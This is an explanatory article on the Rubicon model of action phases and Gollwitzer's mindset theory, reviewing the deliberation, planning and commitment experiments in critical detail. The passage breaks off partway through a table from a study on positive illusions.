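# The Rubicon model of action phases and the psychology of becoming committed

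## What does the Rubicon model say?

The Rubicon model of action phases is a psychological theory of how a person gets from a wish to a finished action. The German psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer developed it in the mid-1980s at the Max Planck Institute for Psychological Research in Munich. They divided action into four phases. A person weighs several wishes, plans how to carry out the chosen one, acts, and then looks back at the result. The person makes a decision between the weighing and the planning, and Heckhausen and Gollwitzer held that this decision changes how the person thinks. They compared it to Julius Caesar's crossing of the river Rubicon in 49 BC, which started a civil war. Students still learn the model. *Fragen und Antworten zur Wiederholung* (Achtziger, Doerflinger and Gollwitzer, 2025), the set of review questions for the sixth edition of Heckhausen's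 textbook, begins with a question about the names of the four phases.

Researchers writing about the Rubicon model use the terms "motivation" and "volition" throughout, both in a narrower sense than in ordinary speech. Motivation covers the processes of weighing wishes and selecting a goal, and volition covers the processes of planning and carrying out a goal already selected. In everyday English, a runner who trains every morning in the rain is highly motivated, but Heckhausen and Gollwitzer would class most of what she is doing as volition.

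### Choosing a goal and carrying it out

The distinction is older than the model. Narziss Ach, the leading figure in the German "will psychology" of the early twentieth century, studied how people carry out intentions and deliberately left aside how they form them. Jutta Heckhausen (2007), in *The Motivation-Volition Divide and Its Resolution in Action-Phase Models of Developmental Regulation*, describes how Ach had people practise pairs of meaningless syllables until *bem* reliably called up *pok*. He then told them to answer with a rhyme instead, such as *rem*, which meant overriding the habit. The more practice an intention could overcome, the stronger Ach judged it to be. He called the force that overrode the habit a "determining tendency".

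Kurt Lewin, writing from the 1920s on, thought that setting a goal and striving for it obey different principles and gave each its own theory, according to Gollwitzer's *Action Phases and Mind-Sets* (1990). He explained the choice of a goal by how much people value an outcome and how likely they think it is. He explained striving by a tension that moves the person towards the chosen goal. Jutta Heckhausen instead reads Lewin as trying to explain the will through ordinary motivation. On her reading, an intention creates a "quasi-need", which has reliable force only if it connects with something the person really needs, however hard she tries. The two readings differ less than they seem to, since one can explain choosing and striving with separate theories and still think that striving gets its force from the needs behind the choice. Jutta Heckhausen adds that Lewin's criticism of Ach, along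 with the rise of behaviourism in America, led psychologists to stop studying the will for more than half a century.

In the meantime, the dominant approach to studying choice was expectancy-value theory, which explains what people choose by multiplying how attractive an outcome is by how likely they think it is. In John Atkinson's 1957 version, success is more attractive the harder the task. If *p* is the person's estimate of the chance of success, the attraction of succeeding is 1 − *p*, and the pull of the task is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). That product is 0.09 for a one-in-ten chance, 0.25 for an even chance and 0.09 again for a nine-in-ten chance. People who hope for success more than they fear failure should therefore prefer tasks of medium difficulty.

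Atkinson hoped that the same quantity would also explain how hard people work once they have started, and how well they do. If so, they should perform best at middling difficulty too. Sometimes they did, but Gollwitzer reports that studies more often failed to find the effect. Atkinson attributed this to some people being "overmotivated" for the task, which meant that researchers would have to find the ideal level of motivation for each task separately. By 1968, Edwin Locke had gathered evidence that people perform better when an experimenter gets them to adopt goals harder than middling ones.

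Heckhausen and Gollwitzer (1987), in *Thought Contents and Cognitive Functioning in Motivational versus Volitional States of Mind*, argued that Atkinson and Locke had been studying different things. Atkinson's model applies to people who have yet to choose. Locke's subjects had already taken on a goal, and people committed to a harder goal put in more effort, an effect that is clearest on tasks where speed counts. The two findings are compatible. A student with a free choice may well pick the problem she has an even chance of solving, but she works harder if she is given a more difficult one and accepts it as her goal.

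This removes the contradiction and gives a reason to explain making a choice separately from carrying it out. It doesn't show that a person's mind works differently before and after a decision, which is a bolder claim. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer made that claim too, writing of a "qualitative leap" in cognitive functioning, and ran experiments to look for it.

Heckhausen and Gollwitzer drew on two predecessors. In 1977, Eric Klinger pointed out that people often try harder when they meet an obstacle. Expectancy-value theory cannot easily explain this, because a setback should lower the expectation of success and therefore the motivation to continue. In 1983, Julius Kuhl revived the old distinction between "choice motivation" and "control motivation", arguing that success in striving depends on how well people shield a goal from competing impulses. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer put both kinds of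 motivation into one sequence so that researchers could study how they relate.

### The four phases

Each phase of the model has a task, and a person who completes it moves on to the next phase. Gollwitzer also assigned each phase a mindset, a way of processing information that suits its task. The example throughout is Lena, an invented second-year psychology student who wonders whether to spend a year studying in Lisbon.

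In the predecisional phase, Lena deliberates. Motives produce more wishes than a person can act on, and she would also like a research job at her home university, which she cannot combine with a year abroad. She compares the feasibility and desirability of the two wishes. Feasibility depends on whether she can get a place by her own efforts and whether her circumstances, time and money allow it. Desirability is the expected value of the outcome. To estimate it, she asks what consequences the year abroad would have, soon and later, how pleasant or unpleasant each would be, and how likely each is.

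To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Lena rates learning Portuguese at +10 and thinks it 90 per cent likely. She rates a lift to her career at +10 with a 40 per cent chance, and loneliness at −6 with a 50 per cent chance. The expected value of the year in Lisbon is 9 + 4 − 3 = 10. If she multiplies this by her 0.8 chance of getting a place, as expectancy-value theorists do, the wish has a strength of 8. The research job has an expected value of 7 and she is 90 per cent sure of getting it, which gives 6.3, so the wish to go to Lisbon is stronger. Real deliberation is seldom this complete. Achtziger and Gollwitzer (2018), in *Motivation and Volition in the Course of Action*, point out that many of these questions have no firm answer and that people usually lack the time to consider them all.

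The model therefore has to explain when deliberation stops. It does so with the facit tendency (compare the German *Fazit*, a conclusion or bottom line), a growing readiness to stop deliberating. The more thoroughly Lena has gone over the consequences, the less she expects to learn from another evening of deliberation, and the more she inclines to settle the matter. She settles it only once she has reached a level of clarity that she set beforehand. That level is higher for decisions that matter more to her, and lower when information is hard to gather and think through. In an experiment that Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Ratajczak published in 1990, people who planned how they would act on a decision they had not yet made reached that decision sooner. This complicates the model, which assigns planning to the next phase, because here planning helped to end the first one.

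The phase ends with the decision. In this model, a high expected value is not enough to make someone act. Lena could think for months that Lisbon is her best option and do nothing about it. She has to turn the wish into a goal intention, a goal that a person has decided to pursue, of the form "I intend to reach Z". Forming a goal intention creates commitment, the state of being bound to a goal after deciding on it, so that whether to pursue it is no longer an open question. Gollwitzer describes the feeling that comes with it as determination, or at least assurance that one will act.

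This first phase is associated with the deliberative mindset, which is open, impartial and concerned with value and feasibility. Gollwitzer derives each feature from what the task requires. Lena will overrate the year if she ignores the loneliness, and she will overrate her chances if she overestimates her abilities. She also cannot know at the outset which information will matter, so it helps to be receptive to information in general.

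In the preactional phase Lena has decided but cannot yet act, perhaps because applications do not open until January. Her task is to work out when, where and how to start. According to Gollwitzer, people plan when they foresee trouble, not before every action. They might plan, for instance, when a good opportunity will be brief or easy to miss, or when other goals keep getting in the way. They may then form implementation intentions, which are plans of the form "if situation Y arises, I will do X". The phase ends when Lena begins to act.

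In the implemental mindset, a person thinks about when, where and how to act, and sees the goal in a favourable light. According to the model, Lena will now attend to deadlines and forms and little else. She will also give the advantages of Lisbon more weight than the drawbacks and be optimistic about her chances. This bias helps her because doubts about whether to go would now only delay the application.

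The actional phase covers everything Lena does towards the goal, from the first form to the last exam in Lisbon. Her task is to see the action through, which means trying harder when things get difficult and coming back to it after interruptions. The goal can guide her even when she isn't consciously thinking about it. She may think of it as spending a year abroad when all goes smoothly, and as getting a form stamped when the enrolment office rejects her papers. Gollwitzer likens the actional mindset to "flow", the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in an activity. Lena shuts out anything that might make her reassess the goal, her route to it or herself. According to Achtziger and Gollwitzer, she still needs to read the cues that steer the action as accurately as possible, so the model does not expect her to see things too optimistically in this phase. The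 phase ends when she concludes the action.

Back home, in the postactional phase, Lena evaluates whether she achieved what she intended. This is easy to judge for passing the year's exams but hard for "learning Portuguese well", which has no natural stopping point. She then asks whether the result was worth as much as she had expected. She may have to wait for the answer, since any benefit to her career could take years to appear. The evaluative mindset that suits this phase is accurate and impartial, like the deliberative one, but in it she compares what she got with what she intended. What she learns should make her next deliberation more realistic.

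If she is satisfied, she deactivates the goal and the sequence ends. If not, she can lower her standard, or keep it and try again with better plans. If she does neither, the goal may keep coming to mind at every partly suitable occasion, taking up attention she needs for her other goals. People seem to let go of a goal more easily when they have something to move on to. Achtziger and Gollwitzer cite Jürgen Beckmann's 1994 finding that people who had scored badly on an intelligence test could stop thinking about it only if they expected to take another.

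The evidence for these four mindsets is very uneven. Gollwitzer and his colleagues have run many experiments on the deliberative and implemental mindsets. The actional and evaluative mindsets are mostly deductions from what the tasks seem to require. Achtziger and Gollwitzer wrote in 2018 that researchers had yet to examine either. *Changing Behavior Using the Model of Action Phases*, a 2020 chapter by Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran, mentions one study of mindsets in the postactional phase.

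### Two intentions and one afternoon

Most people hold several goal intentions at once, so being committed to a goal does not settle what a person will do on a given day. For this the model has two more quantities. Volitional strength is how strongly the person is committed to a goal. The fiat tendency (Latin *fiat*, "let it be done") is the readiness to start acting on that goal now, and it is a product:

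fiat tendency = volitional strength × suitability of the situation

The person starts to act on the intention with the highest fiat tendency. A situation counts as less suitable if a better one for the same goal is likely to come along later. Achtziger and Gollwitzer call this longitudinal competition. When different goals compete for the same occasion, they call it cross-sectional competition.

Suppose Lena has Tuesday afternoon free. The numbers are again invented, with suitability running from 0 to 1. Her volitional strength is 8 for the Lisbon application and 6 for passing her statistics exam. The application needs a signature from a professor who is away until Thursday, and almost anything Lena could do for it on Tuesday would be better done then. Her statistics group is meeting on Tuesday for the last time before the exam.

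| Goal intention | Volitional strength | Suitability on Tuesday | Fiat tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply to Lisbon | 8 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Pass statistics | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 |

Lena goes to the statistics group, although she is more strongly committed to Lisbon. If Tuesday were the professor's only day in the office, suitability for the application might rise to 0.9. The application's fiat tendency would then be 7.2, and she would skip the group.

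Because the model multiplies the two quantities, a suitability of zero prevents action, however strong the commitment. If it added them, a strong enough commitment would lead to action in any situation. Multiplication seems right, since nobody can hand in a form at a closed office. But a researcher who estimates suitability after seeing what Lena did can make the numbers fit any choice. Without an independent measure of suitability, the formula is better read as a statement of which considerations matter and how they combine than as a way to predict what someone will do.

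In the model, volitional strength rises linearly with the motivational tendency, which depends on how desirable and feasible the goal seemed to the person before they chose it. (The example takes the simplest case and sets the two equal, so Lisbon has a strength of 8 both before and after the decision.) This keeps part of Lewin's view as Jutta Heckhausen describes it, since the will still draws its strength from the attraction of the goal. If nothing more were involved, one might suspect that volitional strength was just expected value under a new name.

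Gollwitzer adds that the strength of an intention can change in two ways after the decision. It may decline if the person repeatedly ignores good opportunities to act. It may also rise briefly when she runs into an obstacle, which raises the limit on how much effort she will make. This second assumption incorporates Klinger's observation and sets the model apart from expectancy-value theory. When the enrolment office rejects Lena's papers, her chance of success goes down. Expectancy-value theory predicts that she will want the goal less and ease off, while Gollwitzer expects her to try harder, at least at first.

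### How final is the crossing?

In Caesar's day the Rubicon marked the border between Italy and the province of Cisalpine Gaul, and he made civil war unavoidable by leading his army across it. Taken literally, the metaphor means that a decision cannot be undone. Several statements of the model encourage that reading. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer quoted the words attributed to Caesar, "Alea iacta est" (the die is cast), and described further deliberation after a decision as "precluded". Jutta Heckhausen explains the metaphor as a decision with irrevocable consequences.

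By 1990 Gollwitzer was warning against taking the Rubicon comparison too literally. He wrote that it has less to do with passing a point of no return than with ending incessant deliberation. He repeated the correction almost word for word nearly three decades later (Gollwitzer, in *The Goal Concept*), which suggests that readers had gone on misunderstanding it. Achtziger and Gollwitzer's *Motivation und Volition im Handlungsverlauf*, an earlier German version of the textbook chapter, perhaps uses the image most aptly. It says that Caesar had set off the war and now had to try to win it, so the question that occupied him had changed.

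The milder reading rests on Gollwitzer's idea of commitment as an obligation to a goal, comparable to what people feel towards a relationship or an organisation they belong to. Such an obligation binds a person, but she can still end it. Lena may withdraw her application in March, or decide that one semester in Lisbon will do. The model allows for this in its postactional phase, when people can lower their goals or deactivate them. Other psychologists, especially those working on cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's behaviour), had tied commitment to having acted. Commitment in their sense is somewhat like a point of no return, because deeds are hard to take back.

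Gollwitzer also concedes that the phases can overlap, so Lena may weigh up a summer job while she waits to apply to Lisbon. He adds that not every action needs its own deliberation, because people often resume what they began earlier. Someone who has settled on becoming a psychologist can take up a relevant opportunity without asking again whether the career is worth having. A large step within that career may still call for fresh deliberation, and Gollwitzer's example is going abroad to study.

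Even with so many allowances, the model makes predictions that could turn out false. Gollwitzer still expects that between the decision and the first action Lena will not weigh the pros and cons of going, and that a hindrance will not make her give up at once. People might well do both of these things.

### From two states of mind to four mindsets

In 1987 Heckhausen and Gollwitzer distinguished only two states of mind. In the motivational state, which covered the first and last phases, people were thought to view information realistically and even-handedly. In the volitional state, which covered the two middle phases, they were thought to favour whatever helped them realise the goal. An objection from Hans-Joachim Kornadt in 1988 showed that this division was too crude. A person who is deliberating is also trying to achieve a good decision, and a person carrying out a tricky plan should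 view her situation realistically.

Gollwitzer accepted the point and dropped the scheme. His replacement, now known as the mindset theory of action phases, gives every phase a mindset of its own. He took the concept from the Würzburg school, a group of German psychologists active around 1900. In an experiment of 1904 its founder, Oswald Külpe, showed people four nonsense syllables in different colours for an eighth of a second, having told them beforehand to attend to one feature, such as the position of the colours. They reported that feature very accurately. When he asked about a feature he had not mentioned, such as the letters, they did extremely badly. The Würzburg psychologists concluded that accepting a task prepares the mind to process what the task requires. (The "growth mindset" of the psychologist Carol Dweck, a belief that one's abilities can change, is a different idea.)

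This gave Gollwitzer a way to test the phases. If they are distinct, people should process information differently in each, and the difference should carry over to tasks unrelated to the original goal. Keller and colleagues write that the mindset theory "superseded" the Rubicon model, though it kept all four phases and the crossing between the first two.

Külpe changed what people noticed just by changing their instructions, although none of them had made the kind of decision the model describes. So if people asked to deliberate take in different information from people asked to plan, the reason may simply be that the tasks differ. To test whether the decision itself changes what people take in, an experimenter would have to compare people shortly before and shortly after they decide, keeping everything else about their situation as similar as possible.

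## Does thinking change when a person decides?

Heckhausen and Gollwitzer made this comparison in 1987. They needed a decision that people would take seriously and that the experimenter could time, so that she could randomly assign people to be interrupted just before or just after deciding. They used a choice between two versions of a supposed creativity test.

### Thoughts before and after a choice

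In the first experiment, 82 female students sat in separate cubicles and followed taped instructions. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer told them that the session would measure social sensitivity and creativity. For social sensitivity, each woman picked one of two personal conflicts and wrote a short essay on how to resolve it. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer later told every woman, falsely, that she would have scored higher with the other conflict. They did this to discourage snap judgements in the part of the session they wanted to study.

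That part was the creativity test, in which the women expected to make up a story from one of two sets of pictures, one drab and black-and-white, the other detailed and in colour. Half of the women could choose a set. The experimenter showed them six samples from each and told them to lean back and ponder which would best bring out their creative potential, but not to decide until a green light came on. The other half followed the same procedure but knew that the experimenter would assign them a set.

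The experimenter interrupted some of the choosers 90 seconds after the last sample, while they were still undecided. She let the others choose and interrupted them 90 seconds later, while they waited for their pictures. She interrupted the women without a choice on the same timetable, either before or after they learned which set they would get. Each woman wrote down what she had been thinking during the wait, beginning with her most recent thought.

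Two raters sorted the thoughts and agreed on 97 per cent of their ratings. They counted a thought as deliberative if it concerned the appeal of one kind of picture, the chance of doing well with it, or the deliberation itself ("How do I arrive at a decision?"). They counted it as being about carrying out the task if it concerned which stories to tell or how to tell them. They classed all other thoughts as irrelevant, including those about hunger or the real purpose of the experiment. The form had four questions and each kind of thought could count once per question, so a woman could score at most 4 for any one kind.

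| Average number of thoughts | Before choosing | After choosing | Before assignment | After assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative thoughts, total | 3.34 | 0.79 | 1.11 | 0.84 |
| Appeal of the pictures | 1.16 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Chance of doing well | 1.27 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| The deliberation itself | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Thoughts about carrying out the task | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
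| Irrelevant thoughts, total | 1.30 | 2.57 | 3.21 | 3.60 |
| Purpose of the experiment | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Sights and surroundings | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 1.21 |
| Unfinished business | 0.43 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 1.29 |
| Moods and bodily needs | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

(The irrelevant thoughts in the last column add up to 3.66, so the printed total of 3.60 is probably a slip.)

Women who were about to choose had more than four times as many deliberative thoughts as women who had just chosen, and three times as many as women awaiting assignment, who had waited just as long. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. People deliberated mainly when they had a choice to make, and they mostly stopped once they had made it.

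The women still deliberated somewhat after choosing, although Heckhausen and Gollwitzer had described such deliberation as "precluded". They suggest that the women kept pondering for a little while. But women who had never had a choice scored about the same (0.84 against 0.79), so this may be how often people think about two sets of pictures when they have no decision to make.

After the choice, irrelevant thoughts replaced more of the deliberation than planning did. Deliberative thoughts fell by 2.55, while irrelevant thoughts rose by 1.27 and thoughts about carrying out the task rose by only 0.25. That last rise was from an average of 0.05 to 0.30, or from one thought to about six in a group of about twenty women. It is statistically significant when the choosers are pooled with the women who had no choice (0.11 before, 0.33 after), but these thoughts were rare in every group. Achtziger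 and Gollwitzer cite the experiment as evidence that people in an implemental mindset think more about execution, but don't mention how rare such thoughts were. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer themselves reported a "radical change in focus of concern", which describes the drop in deliberation well but overstates the increase in planning.

Their explanation is that the task needed little planning. The women had not yet seen the pictures for their story, so they had little to prepare, and other thoughts filled the "vacuum". This is plausible, but it also means the experiment was badly suited to testing whether a decision sets off planning.

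Women who were assigned a set of pictures thought about their story about as often as women who had chosen theirs (0.37 against 0.30). Heckhausen and Gollwitzer concluded that it makes no difference who sets a goal, as long as people feel called upon to carry it out, but a dozen or so thoughts are weak evidence for such a broad claim. The groups differed more clearly in how much their minds wandered. Even after the pictures were settled, women with an assigned set had about one more irrelevant thought each than women who had chosen theirs. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer therefore warned psychologists against simply assigning subjects a task and advised letting them choose first.

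However, the experimenter gave all 82 women the same goal from the start, which was to write a creative story. The choosers decided only which pictures to use. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer acknowledge that their subjects chose between means rather than goals, and suspect that a choice of goals would have produced even more thoughts about value. But the women's choice was more like Lena picking a university in Lisbon than like her decision to go to Lisbon, which is the one that counts as the Rubicon.

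The thought reports may also be inaccurate, because people may forget what they were thinking and make something up. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer checked this by looking separately at each woman's most recent thought, which she could hardly have forgotten, and found the same pattern as in the earlier ones.

A more serious worry is that the women merely thought about what the experimenter had told them to think about. Gollwitzer replied in 1990 that nobody had told the undecided women to think about value or success, or told the others to stop. The second point is fair, but the experimenter did ask the undecided women to work out which pictures would best bring out their creative potential, and the raters counted such thoughts under "chance of doing well". The high score before the choice is therefore less impressive than it looks. The drop afterwards still needs explaining, and the obvious explanation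 is that the women had finished choosing.

Gollwitzer thought that his experiment with Heckhausen and Ratajczak answered the objection better. Each participant had an unresolved personal problem, such as whether to break up with a boyfriend. Those who planned how they would carry out the change then described themselves as more determined and closer to deciding, while those who weighed the consequences felt as undecided as before. This links planning to the feeling of having decided, but it doesn't show that people start planning on their own once they have decided.

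### Memory span

In their second experiment, Heckhausen and Gollwitzer tested whether people who are deliberating are more receptive to information in general. They measured memory span, the number of words a person can write down in the right order straight after hearing them. The words were one-syllable nouns unrelated to the choice, in lists of five, six and seven. A woman who got all the five-word lists right, half of the six-word lists and a third of the seven-word lists had a span of 5 + ½ + ⅓ = 5.83.

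Sixty-four women, sixteen to a group, first took the test to provide a baseline. The experimenter then introduced the choice between pictures and gave the test again, to one group before they chose and to another after. A third group had also chosen, but had to watch their mood during the test and signal when they felt ready to be creative. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer expected this group's span to shrink, since they had to keep their intention in mind while memorising words. The control group took the second test before the experimenter had asked them to consider a choice.

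| Group | Baseline span | Second span | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 5.13 | 5.63 | +0.50 |
| After choosing | 5.22 | 5.21 | −0.01 |
| After choosing, watching their mood | 5.41 | 5.22 | −0.19 |
| Control | 5.34 | 5.29 | −0.05 |

Only the rise in span before choosing was statistically significant. Span stayed at its baseline both in the women who had chosen and in the control group, who had decided nothing. If deciding narrowed the mind, the span of the women who had chosen should have dropped below its baseline. The natural conclusion is that deliberating opens the mind and that the effect is gone after the decision. Achtziger and Gollwitzer go too far when they cite the women who had chosen doing worse than those who had yet to choose as support for the idea that the implemental mindset is closed to irrelevant information.

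Gollwitzer conceded most of this in 1990. He noted that span had not fallen significantly after the decision, and he called the evidence for reduced receptivity, which included an experiment on attention, "much weaker" than the evidence for an increase. He suggested that planning a story was too simple a task to produce a strong implemental mindset, which fits the scarcity of planning in the thought reports. But the women who watched their mood were included to provide a more active intention, and their span did not fall significantly either. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer suggested that the intention may still not have been active enough, or that judging one's own mood may itself be a kind of deliberation. Either could be true, but if both explanations are available, it is hard to see what result would have counted against narrowing.

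The evidence for a rise before the choice is also limited, because it comes from only sixteen women. They happened to have the lowest baseline, so part of their gain may be regression to the mean. Still, they finished with the highest span of any group and stayed ahead when Heckhausen and Gollwitzer corrected for the baseline.

Being interrupted in the middle of a decision might also make people more alert in general. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer tested this by repeating the experiment with secondary-school students aged 16 to 19, using sums instead of words. The students added up each of two rows of three digits, then subtracted one total from the other if the top total was larger and added the totals together if the bottom one was. Extra alertness should help with such routine work, but the groups did not differ significantly. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer concluded that deliberating people take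 in more information and do not think better in general. The result fits this conclusion, but failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, and the follow-up used younger people of both sexes.

### Fairy tales and other people's plans

Gollwitzer later used the term "cognitive tuning" for the idea that people more readily call to mind, and more effectively process, thoughts and information suited to their current task. He took the term from research that the psychologist Robert Zajonc began in 1960. In those experiments, some people expected to pass on their impression of a stranger, and others expected to hear other people's impressions of him. The researchers examined how each group organised the information about the stranger and what it left out. Gollwitzer proposed that deliberating and planning tune the mind in a similar way.

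The thought reports of 1987 are weak evidence for tuning because they concern the same task the women were working on. Someone choosing between pictures has to think about the pictures, whatever her state of mind. Gollwitzer predicted that tuning would carry over to unrelated tasks, which would be harder to explain this way because such thoughts are of no use there. Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Steller made this argument against the earlier experiment in *Deliberative and Implemental Mind-Sets* (1990), and said its results might reflect what the experimenter seemed to want. They ran two new experiments, each of which tested for tuning on an unrelated task.

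Ninety-seven male students in Bochum took part in what they were told were two separate studies, one on personal problems and one on creativity. In the first, some of the men named an unresolved personal problem, such as whether to change their major, and listed the good and bad consequences of making a change. Others named a project they meant to finish within three months and wrote down five steps, with a time, place and method for each. A control group looked at photographs of nature for about half an hour. As intended, 24 of the 26 deliberators said they had not yet decided, and 25 of the 26 planners said they had.

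All of the men then added three sentences to each of three unfinished fairy tales. In one, a widowed king has to go to war and knows nobody he can trust with his daughter. In another, a tailor who has drunk too much gets lost at night and comes upon a narrow passage through a rock. The experimenters used different paper, typefaces and writing styles for the two parts of the study, and none of the men guessed that the parts were connected.

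Raters who did not know which group each man was in counted how often his characters deliberated or carried out a goal. For example, they counted a king racking his brains about what to do as deliberating. They counted a king as carrying out a goal if he ordered an officer to stay and guard the princess, or if he wondered how to find such an officer. The results cover 87 men.

| Average number of episodes in the three tales | Deliberators | Control | Planners |
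|---|---|---|---|
| Characters deliberate | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Characters carry out a goal | 5.81 | 6.94 | 7.85 |

The differences in both rows are in the predicted direction. Every group wrote far more about action than about deliberation, as one would expect of fairy tales, where the hero normally has to act before the story can end. The effects are small. What a man had done beforehand accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in how much his characters deliberated and 8 per cent of the variation in how much they acted. Gollwitzer and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach. Both results would also be significant on the usual two-tailed test, though the one for deliberation only barely. The researchers tested for a trend across the three groups, not for a difference between planners and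 the control group, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether planning has an effect of its own.

The second experiment again studied people before or after a real choice. Gollwitzer and colleagues recruited 69 male students in Munich and analysed the results of 51. Most of them had to choose between black-and-white and colour cuttings for a collage. They also saw slides of eight people, each facing a decision. For instance, an elderly lady wonders whether to invite her grandchildren for the summer. They could help in the garden, but they might break her good china. If she decides to invite them, she won't speak to the children before her daughter has agreed, and she will write to her daughter first and then telephone. Each person on the slides had two thoughts about consequences and two about how to proceed, for a total of sixteen of each kind.

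One group saw the slides and took a memory test before choosing their cuttings. Another did both after choosing, while waiting to start with their cuttings. The control group had no choice to make. In the memory test, which followed five minutes of counting the surfaces of geometrical figures, all three groups tried to complete the thoughts from the slides.

| Average number recalled, out of 16 | Before choosing | Control | After choosing |
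|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts about consequences | 7.29 | 6.87 | 6.11 |
| Thoughts about how to proceed | 4.88 | 6.63 | 8.17 |

Men who had yet to choose remembered more about consequences than about procedure, while men who had chosen remembered more about procedure. Neither kind of thought was useful for making a collage. This is the best evidence for tuning from these early experiments, and the overall pattern is stronger than the one in the fairy tales. But it rests mainly on memory for procedure, because the groups did not differ reliably in how well they remembered consequences.

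Adding the two rows gives 12.17 thoughts for the men who had yet to choose, 13.50 for the control group and 14.28 for the men who had chosen. The undecided men thus remembered the least, although undecided people took in the most in the memory-span experiment. Gollwitzer and colleagues do not discuss this discrepancy. No one tested whether the totals differ by more than chance, and remembering a slide after five minutes is not the same as repeating a list of nouns. The undecided men may also have remembered less of what they read because they were attending to the style of the pictures. The experimenter had told them to study the slides in order to decide between colour and black-and-white, whereas the men who had already chosen had no such reason to attend to style.

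The cause of the carry-over is also uncertain. Gollwitzer and colleagues favour practice as the explanation: someone who has just spent half an hour weighing pros and cons has strengthened that way of thinking and will continue with it if the next task permits. Gollwitzer compares this with Abraham Luchins's experiments of 1942, in which people solved several arithmetic problems by one method and then kept using it on problems that called for another. Luchins's subjects had not committed themselves to anything. If practice is enough, the fairy-tale experiment shows that deliberating and planning affect later thinking, but not that making a decision does.

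Practice explains the recall experiment less convincingly, because nobody in it wrote lists of steps. The women who waited after a similar choice in 1987 hardly planned at all, so the men in Munich may not have practiced planning much either. If they hadn't, something about having chosen must have made thoughts about procedure easier to remember, as the model predicts. But a collage may give people more to plan than a story about pictures they have not seen. Gollwitzer and colleagues did not ask the men what they had been thinking while they waited, which would have helped to show whether they had been planning.

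Researchers could also separate the decision from the practice by giving the same exercise to people who have decided and people who have not. In *Pre- versus postdecisional deliberation and goal commitment*, Nenkov and Gollwitzer predicted that a balanced look at the pros and cons would weaken commitment in people who had not yet decided, but that people who had already decided would distort the exercise. If the exercise affects the two groups differently, practice cannot explain the difference, because both groups practised the same thing.

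## Does being committed make people more optimistic, narrower and more persistent?

Later researchers have mostly produced the two mindsets with the written exercise from the fairy-tale experiment, in which people either weigh up an unresolved problem or plan five steps of a project they have already decided on. *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions* (Taylor and Gollwitzer, 1995) describes the first, deliberative version more fully. People list the consequences of making a change, how likely each one is and what difficulties they would expect, and then list the consequences of leaving things as they are. Either version takes 30 to 40 minutes.

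The exercise doesn't make anyone decide anything. Most people have some matters settled and others open, and the booklet determines which kind they think about. Lena, who has decided on Lisbon, could spend the half-hour planning her application or wondering whether to break up with her boyfriend, but she is committed to Lisbon either way. An effect of the exercise therefore shows what planning or deliberating does to people, not necessarily what being committed does.

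### A light that nobody controlled

In 1989 Gollwitzer and Ron Kinney tested whether planning makes people overestimate their control over events. Gollwitzer recalls in *Why We Thought That Action Mind-Sets Affect Illusions of Control* (2003) that they borrowed a task from Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson. In each trial, a person chooses whether to press a button and then sees whether a light comes on. After many trials she estimates, in per cent, how much control she had. If the light comes on equally often whether or not she presses, she has none. Alloy and Abramson had found that people who are not depressed still tend to think they have some control when the light comes on 75 per cent of the time either way, seemingly because they mistake frequent success for influence. When it comes on only 25 per cent of the time either way, they recognise that they have none.

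In the first experiment everyone had two of these devices. Gollwitzer and Kinney told the deliberating group to switch between them and find out which one they did better on. They told the planning group to fix the order in advance and then turn the light on as often as possible. When the light came on often, the planners, unlike the deliberators, believed that they controlled it. Gollwitzer was uneasy about this result because the instructions alone could have produced the difference. A person comparing two devices needs accurate judgements, while a person trying to turn on a light may do better if she is confident.

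In the second experiment, Gollwitzer and Kinney had deliberators and planners do the written exercise before using a single device that lit up 75 per cent of the time. A control group started on the device straight away, and everyone received the same instructions for it. The deliberators gave low estimates of their control over the light, significantly lower than those of either other group. The planners gave the highest estimates, but in Taylor and Gollwitzer's account they only "tended" to exceed the control group. There is clear evidence that deliberating removes much of people's usual illusion of control, but weaker evidence that planning adds to it.

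Two correlations fit the theory. The more important deliberators considered their problem, the less control they claimed. Planners claimed more control if they expected to be more frustrated should their project fail. Expected frustration is about the closest thing the experiment has to a measure of the planners' commitment, so this second correlation is more direct evidence about commitment than the group averages are. But people who would be badly frustrated by failure may differ from others in many ways, and those differences could explain the correlation.

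Planning had a clearer effect in a follow-up by H. Wulf with severely depressed patients. Patients who deliberated and those in the control group gave the realistic, low estimates of their control that Alloy and Abramson had found in depressed people, while those who planned claimed a great deal of control. This may be because low estimates have more room to rise than to fall. The study is an unpublished master's thesis from 1991, so its findings are tentative.

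### Mood, self-esteem and risk

People may have no firm opinion about how well they can turn on a light by pressing a button, because the task is unfamiliar, but they have had years to form an opinion of themselves. Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in 1988 that mentally healthy people hold mildly flattering illusions about their qualities, their control over events and their future. Taylor and Gollwitzer proposed that such people can still make sensible decisions because they suspend these illusions while they deliberate.

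They tested this with American students, 81 in the first study and 70 in the second, who did one of the two exercises and then filled in questionnaires. To measure how safe from misfortune the students felt, they asked them to rate their own risk of divorce, mugging and so on, and then the risk for the average student of their sex. They subtracted the first rating from the second, so a positive score means that a student feels safer than average. Since students in general cannot be safer than the average student, a clearly positive group average suggests an illusion. Control groups of 22 and 31 students answered only the questionnaires.

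| Average score | Deliberating | Control | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: mood | −2.52 | 10.05 | 11.30 |
| Study 1: safety from misfortune | 6.00 | 6.05 | 9.71 |
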